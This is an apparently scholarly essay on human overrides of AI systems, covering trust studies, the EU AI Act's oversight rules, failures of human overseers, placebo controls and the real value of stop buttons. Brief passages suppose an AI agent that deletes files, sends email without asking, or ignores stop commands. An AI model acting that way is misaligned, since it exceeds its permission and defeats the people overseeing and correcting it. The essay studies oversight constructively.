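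People can rely heavily on an AI system that they openly distrust. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One of them, a medical student, discovered that a chatbot had invented an important figure in its investment advice. He laughed it off and became no more cautious, explaining that he had never had any trust to break. The study found that people kept using chatbots because they felt more capable with them, which is different from feeling in control of them. People may well keep using coding agents for the same reason.

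Interruptions are also hard to interpret. According to jc-aiwiki, the rate at which users interrupted Claude Code rose from 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. Experienced users also approved actions automatically more often, so treating interruptions as distrust and automatic approval as trust would give contradictory results.

The two trends are consistent if people are changing how they supervise. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who approves everything in advance can only step in while the agent is working. Experienced users may also be better at noticing when the agent has gone wrong. They may trust it to do most things well and still watch for particular mistakes, which is roughly what calibrated trust requires. However, we cannot tell from the rates alone whether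 users interrupted at the right moments.

All of these users could interrupt the agent at any time, so even a perfect measure of their trust would not show how the override affected it. A company could learn more by giving a new undo function to a random half of its users and asking both halves, before anyone had used it, how often they expected the agent to make a mistake.

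## Does it help when someone else holds the override?

Most people affected by automated decisions cannot override them, but an institution may assure them that someone else can. A hospital may tell a patient that a doctor can correct the program that reads her scan, and a benefits office may tell a claimant that an official can stop the program that flags his file. Suppose the wholesaler tells Daniel, the pharmacist without a stop button, that one of its clerks can cancel a bad order from his program. Daniel has no more control than before, and he now depends on a clerk he has never met.

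With his own button, Daniel would face less risk and have less need to trust anyone. The clerk's button reduces Daniel's risk only if the clerk is competent and paying attention, so Daniel has to trust the clerk as well as the program. The psychologist Albert Bandura called control through other people "proxy agency". On Miller's minimax account, the clerk's button could calm Daniel as much as his own would, if he believed the clerk would stop the worst orders.

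### A doctor in the room

In an online experiment, Naomi Aoki found that people's initial trust in an AI system was higher if they learned that humans still took part in the decision (*The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"*, 2021). People form initial trust before they have seen the system or its overseers at work, so the result shows only the effect of being told about human oversight.

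In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) measured how much a human overseer matters to patients compared with other things they want. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI model would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person compared six pairs of visits, which differed at random in whether a clinician was present, how well the AI performed, who had approved it and what data its developers had used. Participants chose the visit they preferred in each pair and rated their trust in each diagnosis from one to five.

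A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. Approval by the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, added 11.1 points, and certification by the local hospital added 7.8. An AI that did as well as a general practitioner, rather than worse, added 19.1 points, and one that did better than a specialist added 32.5.

The trust ratings followed the same pattern, with one exception. Having a clinician present and having an AI that performed as well as a general practitioner attracted people to a visit about equally, but the AI's performance raised trust in the diagnosis more. The clinician may have appealed to people for reasons other than trust in the diagnosis, perhaps because she could also answer questions. The descriptions said only that she was present, not that she could overrule the AI, so any extra trust in the diagnosis may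 have been trust in her.

An explicit assurance had a similar effect in an experiment by Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*. They showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Some labels stated that the patient's own health care provider had verified the results. When choosing between two labels, patients were more likely both to trust and to accept an app whose label included this statement.

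When patients rated labels one at a time, the statement multiplied the odds of a stronger intention to use the device by 1.47, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 60 per cent. It also made them want a second opinion less, which is understandable because the provider had already given one. Information about the provider's oversight also reduced patients' doubts about the device and increased their trust in it. They may have been rating the device together with the provider's check, just as Ruth might count the button as part of her program.

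In another survey, *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026), whether people considered automated medical decisions helpful and fair depended more on their confidence in the professional using the technology than on their trust in the technology itself. Participants in an Australian survey, *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), wanted a doctor to review AI-generated summaries before patients saw them.

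Some people want both personal control and human oversight. One participant in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, wanted to be able to opt out at any time. Another would worry about a system that made decisions without a human overseer, but added, "that is the point of having the system, not so?"

### The driver nobody mentioned

People may also assume that a human is in charge even when no one has told them so. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, showed more than 450 people from over 30 countries pairs of imaginary AI systems and asked which they would trust more and why. One pair was an autonomous truck and an autonomous overnight bus. Many people preferred the bus because they assumed it would still have a driver, although the description didn't mention one. Inie wanted to map people's reasons rather than count them, so we don't know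 how common this assumption was.

Such assumptions can hide part of the effect of an assurance. Suppose that believing in a human overseer raises trust by one point, and that half of the people who read nothing about an overseer assume there is one. The average trust of this comparison group will then be only half a point lower than that of people who received the assurance. Telling the comparison group that nobody will check the decision would solve this problem but might alarm them, as the warning about caffeine may have alarmed the students without an antidote.

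*In AI We Trust?* (2019) found that participants trusted an AI's decisions more if people had trained it than if its training was automated. When a human made the decision, how the AI had been trained made no difference to their trust. The researchers concluded that people want a human somewhere in the process. But training a model does not let someone stop its later decisions, so some of the trust that people place in human involvement may have little to do with control.

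### A colleague's check or one's own settings

In a 2024 survey by the software company Salesforce, 35 per cent of respondents said human checks on an AI's output would increase their trust, and 32 per cent said more control for users would. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and compares the two approaches in an experiment on hiring.

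Their 181 participants played a team leader who had to rate how well three applicants suited a job. They rated each applicant, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system, and then gave a final rating. The researchers used these ratings to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (recommendation − first rating)

If someone's first rating is 60, the recommendation is 80 and the final rating is 66, the weight is 6/20, or 0.3. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it completely.

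| What participants learned or did | People | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Received the AI's recommendation | 46 | 0.06 |
| Set the AI's priorities themselves | 44 | 0.30 |
| Learned that a colleague had used the AI to reach the recommendation | 47 | 0.25 |
| Learned that an experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendations | 44 | 0.33 |

After correction for four comparisons, only the verified recommendations had significantly more weight than the plain ones (p = 0.011). Setting the priorities had almost as large an effect, but its p-value of 0.023 was above the corrected threshold of 0.0125. The averages for people who set the priorities and for the two groups with a colleague differed by only 0.01. With a standard error of 0.09, the true difference could be almost 0.2 in either direction, so this does not prove that the two kinds of control work equally well.

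A few extreme scores may also have pulled down the average for the group with plain recommendations, where weights varied most. The measure becomes erratic when a person's first rating is close to the recommendation. For example, someone who lowers a rating from 79 to 76 after a recommendation of 80 gets a weight of −3. The published test of all four groups (p = 0.041) also appears to include 187 people rather than 181, and a p-value this close to 0.05 could cross it if a few people were added or removed.

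Even if the effect is real, control may not be its cause. All the participants, including those in the "low control" group, made the final decision themselves. The priority settings gave only placebo control, since they did not change the recommendations. The colleague's check gave people a reason to think the advice was correct. A team leader who gives more weight to checked advice may be responding to that evidence, without feeling that anyone is in control. The researchers also did not measure trust, which they distinguish from use.

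Earlier studies of advice from people who use AI had mixed results. In one cited by Zysk and colleagues, people rated such advice no better than purely AI-generated advice and worse than purely human advice. In another, customers responded better when a human was clearly in control of the AI. A human's involvement may reassure people only if they know what that human does with the system.

General information about AI seems to have little effect on trust. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) gave each of 280 Italians one of three texts: a history of AI, an account of its abilities or, as a comparison, a recipe for tiramisu. The participants then rated imaginary AI tools for medicine, insurance and personal relationships on a seven-point scale. The text they had read made no significant difference to their trust (p = 0.203),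 but the field did, with insurance tools trusted most and relationship tools least.

None of these texts described who could control the AI, so the experiment does not contradict Aoki's result. A description may need to give people a specific reason for trust. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 when researchers described practical benefits of using AI for routine official tasks. Having a doctor check the diagnosis also gives a patient a specific reason for trust, whereas a history of AI gives her no information about her rash.

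### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those that employers use to select job applicants and public authorities use to assess claims for benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

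- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organizations that use high-risk systems must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

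Many of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review reported that month, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the overseer, not the person affected by the decision, the power to intervene. A rejected job applicant still has to trust that someone looked at the program's recommendation and was willing to disagree with it. The law can require a working stop button, but that doesn't help the applicant if the overseer doesn't recognize a bad decision.

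### Overseers who cannot oversee

Ben Green examined 41 policies on the oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. They follow algorithms too readily in some cases and too reluctantly in others, and they judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's forecasting experiment had the same difficulty, changing the worst recommendations slightly less often than the rest.

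An AI system's errors can also distort the judgement of the person who is supposed to catch them. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly if they saw it before judging the case themselves. An overseer who sees the system's answer first may therefore be a weaker check than one who starts with the case.

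Green's larger objection is that oversight rules can legitimize flawed tools. An agency may find a faulty algorithm easier to defend if an official signs off on its decisions. If the official cannot find the faults, the public gets a false sense of security, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities combined an AI system for finding suspected fraud with human oversight and still wrongly asked more than 20,000 parents to repay significant sums, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. Human overseers therefore do not guarantee protection, though it is unclear from this case whether the officials failed to see the errors or lacked the power or the will to correct them.

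In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a related mistake they call the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a human to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and expect the pair to combine the strengths of both. But the human may have no chance to use theirs. If the wholesaler's clerk has to check 600 orders in an eight-hour shift, he has 48 seconds for each. A researcher quoted in *The algorithm will see you now?*, Michigan Medicine's article about Bracic and colleagues' study, warns that clinicians may lack the training, time or skill for such checks.

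The trust experiments make Green's worry more serious. Bracic and colleagues did not tell participants how often the clinician would catch the AI's mistakes, yet her presence raised trust. Daniel might likewise trust his program more after hearing about the clerk, whether the clerk stops half of the bad orders or none. But he would receive the wrong stock twice as often if the clerk stopped none. An assurance that raises trust equally in both cases cannot produce calibrated trust.

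### Who takes the blame

An overseer with little actual control may still be held responsible for the outcome. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator similarly absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Drivers who must take over from an automated car too late to prevent a crash could be blamed in the same way.

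*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) supports her concern. It finds that failures in systems with a human overseer are often beyond the overseer's control, and recommends taking the system's design into account when assigning legal responsibility. Otherwise, blaming the overseer could make oversight worse, because an official who must justify a decision only when it departs from the program's advice has a good reason to follow that advice.

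### Overseers with training and authority

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this criticism, because many of the failures involve people who lacked the information, skill or power to disagree. A paper summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute contrasts such "token humans" with people who may consider additional information and override a system. The paper argues that real authority leads to better results, and that it is more feasible where people have experience making the decisions without an automated system.

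De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova provided evidence of this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of workers who screened reports of child abuse and neglect in an American county with the help of a program's risk scores. A technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong, and the workers followed these less often than the correct ones. Unlike Sele and Chugunova's participants, the workers had experience of the work and other information about each case, which gave them some basis for noticing that a score did not fit.

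These results are consistent with Green's position, since he does not claim that oversight always fails. He proposes that agencies should have to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable and that people can oversee it as planned. He also proposes that the public should be able to review this evidence. The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Article 26 requires competent overseers with authority, but their competence on paper is not a measure of how many errors they catch.

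An organization could measure that directly. The wholesaler could add some deliberately wrong orders to the clerk's queue, then count how many he stops and how many good orders he cancels by mistake. If he stopped 70 per cent of the bad orders, Daniel could expect the wrong stock on about one night in 333 instead of one in 100. If he stopped only 5 per cent, it would be one night in 105, and the clerk's presence would give Daniel hardly any reason to trust the program more.

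## How far can the feeling of control exceed real control?

The wholesaler's clerk stops some of the bad orders, but a placebo control gives people no real control. It is a button or setting that seems to work but has no effect, or only a random one. The "door close" button in some lifts is an example, and people in a hurry press it anyway. Placebo controls are useful in experiments because they keep actual control at zero, so any control people feel is an illusion.

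### Choosing a lottery ticket

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the real odds warrant. In her best-known experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets, each a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven chose their own card, and 26 received a card that matched one somebody else had chosen. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

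*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes another of Langer's experiments, in which some people learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket over several days and others learned them all at once. Everyone could then exchange the ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. The old ticket was kept by 64 per cent of those who had learned their numbers gradually and 32 per cent of the others. The people who kept it gave up a better chance of winning for a ticket they felt involved with, much as Ruth might turn down a more accurate ordering program because it had no button.

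People may ask a high price for a card without expecting it to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, point out that people who chose a card may simply have liked the player on it, or may have dreaded selling a card that went on to win. Selling prices can therefore change while the belief stays the same, which is also the weakness of reliance as a measure of trust.

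Other researchers had mixed results when they tested the effect of choice. A 2015 post on a statistics blog, *the illusion of the illusion of control*, quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and three colleagues, who failed to reproduce such findings in all four of their experiments. But *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) reports that people who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and thought they were more likely to win.

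Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first nine, people who chose their own lottery numbers or chocolates were no more optimistic than people who received them at random. In the tenth, participants could bet up to 50 cents on a number from one to six. When every number had a 35 per cent chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average whether or not they had chosen their number. When the chances ranged from 10 to 60 per cent depending on the number, so that choosing was a real advantage, choosers bet 25 cents and the others bet 20.

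A winning bet paid three times the stake, so anyone who picked the best number would get back 1.8 times their stake on average. Choosers still bet only half of what they had. Many people dislike risking money even at good odds, so the low bets don't prove that choosers underrated their control, but they did not bet as though they overrated it.

An effect did appear when the researchers hid a dollar in one of several identical boxes and asked people how likely it was to be in theirs. With three boxes, people who chose their box said 35.6 per cent on average, and people who received one at random said 32.1 per cent. But this difference could arise even if choosing changed no one's mind. Suppose ten people in every hundred already believe that the middle box is lucky. If they can choose, all ten take the middle box and report that it has a better chance than the others. If a computer assigns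 the boxes, only three or four of the ten get the middle box, so the choosers look more confident as a group.

To test this explanation, the researchers asked some people about the boxes before anyone had chosen. They concluded that the mistaken beliefs came first and guided the choice. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. Before choosing, 21 per cent said the boxes had unequal chances. The figure was 22 per cent both among those who had chosen a box and among those who had received one at random. People who believed in things like fate and horoscopes were more likely to say the chances were unequal.

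Clark and Wohl suspect that Klusowski and colleagues refuted a theory that few people hold. In Clark and Wohl's view, lottery players pick family birthdays because they already think those numbers are special, and choice may be only one of several things that strengthen such a belief. They describe lottery players fairly, but they also concede that giving someone a choice doesn't create the belief. If choosing a box doesn't make people think better of it, merely having an override button probably won't make them think better of a program.

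### Pressing a button and winning

The evidence looks different when people act and then see a result. Clark and Wohl describe a button on some slot machines that stops the spinning reels. The machine settles the outcome when the reels start, so the button cannot affect it. Yet many gamblers who press the button just before a win feel that they caused it. Similarly, in learning experiments, people are most likely to see a connection that isn't there between their actions and the outcomes when they act often and good outcomes are common.

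Someone who presses the stop button on every spin of a slot machine that often pays out meets both conditions for an illusion of control, because she acts often and often gets a good result. Ruth's program nearly always orders well, but she never presses her button, so she has no successes to credit to it. A pharmacist who often changed small details of good orders would be at greater risk of the illusion, because most of those orders would turn out well whatever she did.

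None of these experiments can establish whether people generally overestimate their control. Collins points out in *The illusion of the illusion of control* that people who have no control can err only by overestimating it. Anyone who is unsure and guesses a middling amount will therefore appear to have an illusion of control, though the same guess would be too low for a control that works nine times in ten. Klusowski and colleagues mention such guesses as a possible explanation for some earlier results. To find out whether people misjudge a stop button, researchers would have to give them buttons that work at different rates and compare their estimates with those rates.

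### A slider that shuffled the posts

Kristen Vaccaro and her colleagues studied placebo controls in software in *The illusion of control* (2018). Participants browsed a social media feed, some of them with settings that were supposed to adjust it. Those with settings were more satisfied, even when the settings had only random effects. In an online experiment, a slider labelled as controlling the popularity of the posts raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, although it only shuffled them.

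Vaccaro and a partly new team later found a much smaller effect in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025). They had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had no setting, some had a slider that filtered posts by their number of likes, some had a slider that shuffled them, and some had a button that only swapped the first two threads. The researchers estimated that a slider raised satisfaction by about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with a 96 per cent chance that the true gain was below 0.45.

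They think the older placebo may have been useful. Participants in the 2018 experiment saw ten posts at a time, and moving the slider gave them new ones. In the later experiment they could get more posts by scrolling, so a shuffle added little. If so, part of the original effect came from a control that was useful, though it was labeled as doing something else.

Only 28 per cent of the people with the shuffling slider used it, so this experiment also tested the effect of having an option without using it. The researchers had proposed that people might value being able to take control even if they never did so. But in the main experiment, those who left a slider alone neither felt more in control nor enjoyed the feed more than people without one.

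In follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users, people who had a slider but left it alone felt more in control than people without one, but did not enjoy the feed more. Hsu and colleagues suggest that people who left the slider alone may have taken "I felt in control" to mean that they could have changed the feed, while those who used it took the statement to mean that they had changed the feed. Perhaps only the second feeling makes a feed more enjoyable.

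This is some of the most direct evidence on the subject. It goes against the claim that an unused option makes people think better of a system, but it isn't decisive. People who ignored the slider may have differed from the start. The researchers adjusted for several differences, including how much people expected to like the feed, but the follow-up groups were small (37 cases of an unused slider and 49 without a setting). People also have little reason to want an override after only a minute with a feed.

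People who used a slider felt slightly more in control, and the estimated effect was no larger for the slider that worked than for the one that shuffled. Using the shuffling slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent. So people's feeling of control did not follow their actual control, although the feeling was weak in both groups.

Satisfaction with a feed is also different from trust. Hsu and colleagues asked people whether they had enjoyed browsing and were satisfied with what they saw at the end. Someone can enjoy a page of photographs while distrusting the company that selected them. Nobody in the experiment stood to lose anything if the selection was bad, either. Honeycutt and colleagues did measure trust, and they found no benefit from a placebo control. People who wrongly believed that a program was learning from their feedback trusted it no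 more than others did.

### When people find out

People may take a long time to discover that a control does nothing. In the 2018 study, participants whose feeds did not change as they expected often blamed themselves, whether or not the settings worked. If Ruth pressed a disconnected button and the order arrived anyway, she might also blame herself and assume she had pressed it too late. But a delivery of the wrong medicine is much clearer evidence than a feed with too few popular posts, so she would probably suspect the button after the second or third wrong delivery.

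A false sense of control can do harm before anyone discovers that it is false. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people chose to share more personal information when they had more detailed control over who saw it. Those controls were real, but the result shows why placebo controls can be dangerous. A person who believes she can limit the damage may accept a larger risk, and if the control doesn't work, she is worse off than someone who never had it.

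A company can also lose money when a setting is found to give less control than it appeared to. Facebook offered a setting that appeared to restrict personal data to a user's friends, but it kept sharing the data with outside apps those friends used. It was later sued and settled for $5 billion. Hsu and colleagues warn that people who have lost trust in settings may also stop benefiting from ones that work. For instance, some people believe they still see personalized ads after turning them off.

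These examples make a loss of trust likely but do not measure it. Hsu and colleagues did not ask people to rate the feed again after telling them that the slider was a placebo. An experimenter could do this with pharmacists who use an ordering program with a disconnected stop button. After a month, the experimenter would tell some of them that the button was disconnected, then ask all of them to rate the program, its other controls and the company that made it. I expect trust in the company would fall the most, since the program would have ordered as well as before, but this would need to be tested.

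People may also discover that an override doesn't work only when they most need it, such as when they first press a stop button while an agent is deleting their files. Discovering that a popularity slider is fake matters less, because the user has wasted only a few seconds.

### What an override is worth

An override button can work and still give people much less control than they think. An intervention prevents harm only if the person notices the error, judges it correctly and acts in time, and the override takes effect. The earlier examples with Ruth treated the chance of catching an error as a single number. That number is the product of the chances of these four steps, each calculated only over the cases where the previous steps succeeded.

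Take an invented AI agent that carries out 1,000 actions, 20 of them wrong, at a cost of 100 each. Its user notices half of the errors. She correctly judges 80 per cent of those to be worth stopping, acts in time on 70 per cent of the ones she wants to stop, and the agent obeys 90 per cent of the commands she gives in time. Her chance of averting any one error is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252

She therefore averts 25.2 per cent of the 20 errors, or about five, which saves 504. She also intervenes needlessly ten times, wasting 20 worth of her time on each occasion, or 200 in total. The override reduces the total loss from 2,000 to 1,696.

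If the agent never obeyed, overriding it would prevent no losses and the needless interventions would still add 200, so the loss would rise to 2,200. Yet the user would press the button just as rarely. The table also includes a case in which the agent obeys as before but the user notices only one error in five.

| | Button presses | Cost of errors | Cost of needless interventions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
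| No override | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Override as described | about 16 | 1,496 | 200 | 1,696 |
| User notices one error in five | about 12 | 1,798 | 200 | 1,998 |
| Agent never obeys | about 16 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 |

(The figures leave out the time she spends on justified interventions, and assume that she keeps making the same number of needless ones.)

A user who stops paying close attention can lose almost all the benefit of an override button that works perfectly. With these numbers, the override is worth having only if she averts more than one error in ten. She could well avert fewer if she trusts the system and monitors it less, as the operators in Muir and Moray's simulated plant did. Speed matters too, because drivers who take many seconds to respond to a mild warning may have little chance of acting in time.

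In this example, the company would do better to help people see what the agent is doing than to make the button more reliable. If the agent obeyed every command instead of 90 per cent of them, the user would save another 56. If she noticed 60 per cent of the errors instead of half, she would save another 101. An engineer might still work on the button, because its reliability is the easiest part to test.

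A user may make the same mistake in judging her own safety. If she tries the button a few times and the agent nearly always stops, she may feel protected against nearly all its errors. The agent obeys 90 per cent of her commands, but she averts only 25 per cent of its errors. The control she feels can therefore be more than three times her real control, even if the company has not deceived her. With a placebo control, real control is zero, so the ratio has no upper limit.

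We can learn very little about an override's value from how rarely people use it. People press the buttons in the second and last rows of the table equally often, about 16 times in 1,000 actions, but the first is worth having and the other does more harm than good. If each error caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the working button would reduce the total loss by 4,840 instead of 304, with the same number of presses. To distinguish these cases, someone would also need to know how many errors occurred, how much loss they caused and what happened after each press.

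### Control offered as reassurance

Some people defend controls meant mainly to comfort. In the experiment by Sanderson and colleagues, a dial that did nothing seemed to protect patients from panic, although a later study with a working dial found no benefit. Clark and Wohl cite studies in which illusory beliefs about control improved the well-being of people who were ill, grieving or old. If someone can't change a situation and a harmless button makes it easier to bear, removing the button for the sake of honesty may seem unkind.

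Computer scientists have called this "benevolent deception", meaning deception that the people deceived would approve of. Designers of fake buttons at pedestrian crossings can argue that little depends on them. Many patients appear to accept similar reasoning. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 76 per cent of people found a placebo treatment acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21 per cent thought placebos were never acceptable.

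Hsu and colleagues think that placebo settings in social media are rarely justified, but they allow exceptions. For example, a platform might ignore a request for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder, on the grounds that she would endorse the decision if she understood it. This is a harder case than the crossing button, because the platform would be overruling her request as well as misleading her. It would also have to be right about her illness and what she would want.

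The main objection to placebo controls is that they prevent people from basing their decisions on the truth. In medicine, opponents also fear that patients will lose trust in doctors who deceive them, and the American Medical Association's guidelines forbid placebo treatment without the patient's informed consent. American and European consumer law also restricts deception. Under the American rule that Hsu and colleagues describe, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. Whether a stop button works would surely affect someone's decision to let an AI agent handle her email.

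Those who offer people control may also profit from making them overestimate it. Langer noted that gambling companies could increase their revenue by adding features that make players feel in control. The company that sells Ruth's program would also gain if a fake button persuaded more pharmacists to buy it, while the pharmacists would have to deal with the consequences of the bad orders. Green's criticism of human oversight is similar, since an official's signature can make a faulty algorithm easier to defend.

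I think the objections are decisive when people rely on an override for protection. A user with a fake stop button may give an agent access to her files because she thinks she can halt it, whereas a patient with a fake dial breathes the same air as before and is harmed little if the deception fails. The likely benefit is also small, judging by the 0.13-point gain in satisfaction in the later feed experiment. The case against deception is weaker for a button nobody relies on, such as one in a lift, but there is also less to gain from it.

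A control can reassure people without deceiving them. The button in Glass and Singer's experiments would have stopped the noise, and people benefited from it even when they did not press it. A company may reasonably add a stop button mainly because customers feel better with one, as long as the button works and the company describes its limits accurately. Dietvorst and colleagues told people how far they could adjust each forecast, and many chose to use the forecasts even when they could change them by only two percentiles.

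Even an override button that works can leave users with the blame for errors they miss, as Elish warned of human overseers. A company that offers control mainly as reassurance should therefore not hold users responsible for everything they could in theory have stopped.

### More than a stop button

People can have ways to intervene in a system without stopping it entirely. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) describes interventions as temporary changes to an automated system's behavior, after which it resumes normal operation. He arranges them by how much planning they require from the person.

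| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects a decision for now | Halting automatic parking until a group of children has passed |
| 2 | Takes over in detail or changes one decision | Driving through roadworks by hand |
| 3 | Temporarily changes data, a threshold or a rule | Making the car go more slowly through beautiful scenery |
| 4 | Changes something to see what happens | Raising an alarm threshold to test whether the alarm is necessary |
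| 5 | Changes how the system will act for a period in the future | Reducing the watering of a garden for several days |
| 6 | Changes several linked processes and allows for side effects | Delaying several household appliances until the sun is out |

Ruth's stop button is at the first level. If she could also change the quantity of one medicine, she would not have to cancel a whole order because of one mistake. This matters because people hesitate to use a disruptive control. Herrmann argues that an emergency stop can cause a costly interruption and a slow restart, so people tend to let the process run or find an unofficial way around it.

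Switching a system off can also create a new danger. Some truck drivers turn off their automatic emergency braking on stretches of motorway where cars often merge close in front of them, and then forget to turn it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the automatic braking for a set time and shows when it is active again, so drivers don't have to remember to turn it back on.

Herrmann derived the six levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, and he acknowledges he has not tested them. He also thinks laboratory tests would be difficult, because people intervene in exceptional situations that researchers cannot easily anticipate or reproduce. The levels are still a useful reminder that more options do not always mean more control, because the higher levels require a person to predict what a change will do, and someone in a hurry may misjudge the effect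 or run out of time.

### Showing what can still be undone

Users can overestimate an override because they don't know which actions it covers. The TaskVM console, which people trusted more than a chat window, addresses this by marking each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Yang and colleagues borrow the term "compensatable" from database design, where it describes a step that can't be erased but that a later step can make up for. Before a rollback, the console previews which steps it would restore and flags effects that it cannot repair automatically.

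A medicine order can pass through all three categories. Ruth can reverse it completely by cancelling it before it leaves. Once the wrong medicine has arrived, she can send it back and order the right one, which takes time and postage. If a patient has already taken it, nothing on her screen can undo that. If the button were labelled "undo" at every stage, she would feel equally in control each time, although her actual control would be shrinking.

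Marking irreversible actions also helps a designer decide when the system should ask first, as the students wished OpenClaw had done with the email. If an agent asked for approval only before these actions, people would see fewer requests and might read them more carefully. This depends on accurate labels. If an agent labeled a payment reversible because the bank usually refunds mistakes, its user would be overconfident in the cases where the bank refused.

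People also need to see whether an intervention worked. Herrmann recommends that the screen show when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control during it. With a display like TaskVM's, which also checks each change, a user whose command failed would have less reason to blame herself, as people did with the feed settings. She might also still have time to try something else.

### Rehearsing and measuring

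People who almost never use an override learn little from experience about how well it works or how well they use it. Rehearsals can make up for this. A company could ask users to halt a harmless task now and then. Drivers and plant operators could practise overrides in a simulator, which would also slow the loss of manual skill that Bainbridge described.

Herrmann describes a plant operator who tests an AI system's judgement rather than her own. The system warns her that a pump will soon fail. She keeps a spare pump ready and deliberately ignores the warning to see whether the pump fails. If it keeps running, she has learned something about how far to trust the next warning, and the spare pump has limited the risk. Here a control helps calibrate her trust because she uses it to gather evidence.

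Employees need permission to intervene as much as they need practice. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's result only if their organization protects them when they do, and that managers should prepare and encourage them. He also suggests having employees decide what they would do before they look at the system's proposal. An employee who expects trouble whenever she stops the system needlessly will do so less often, but she will probably also let more errors through.

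An organization can measure each of the four chances separately. It can plant errors, as the wholesaler could in the clerk's queue, see who notices them, and ask those people what they would do. It can run timed drills and record how many people act before the error takes effect. It can also send stop commands during test runs, including when the system is busy or the network is slow, and record how often the system stops.

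A few successful tests can make an override button seem more reliable than it is. A button that fails one time in ten has about a 35 per cent chance of passing ten tests in a row, and about a 4 per cent chance of passing 30. Testers would need many more trials to detect a button that fails one time in a hundred, and they would have to repeat the tests after each software update.

Herrmann recommends documenting interventions and reviewing afterwards whether they were reasonable. Repeated corrections of the same kind suggest that someone should change the system permanently. Such a record would also let a company give users a number instead of a vague promise of control. Ruth's screen might show that in the last 200 drills, pharmacists caught 50 of the bad orders before they left. She might then trust the program and its button less, but she would have a good reason to look at tonight's order.
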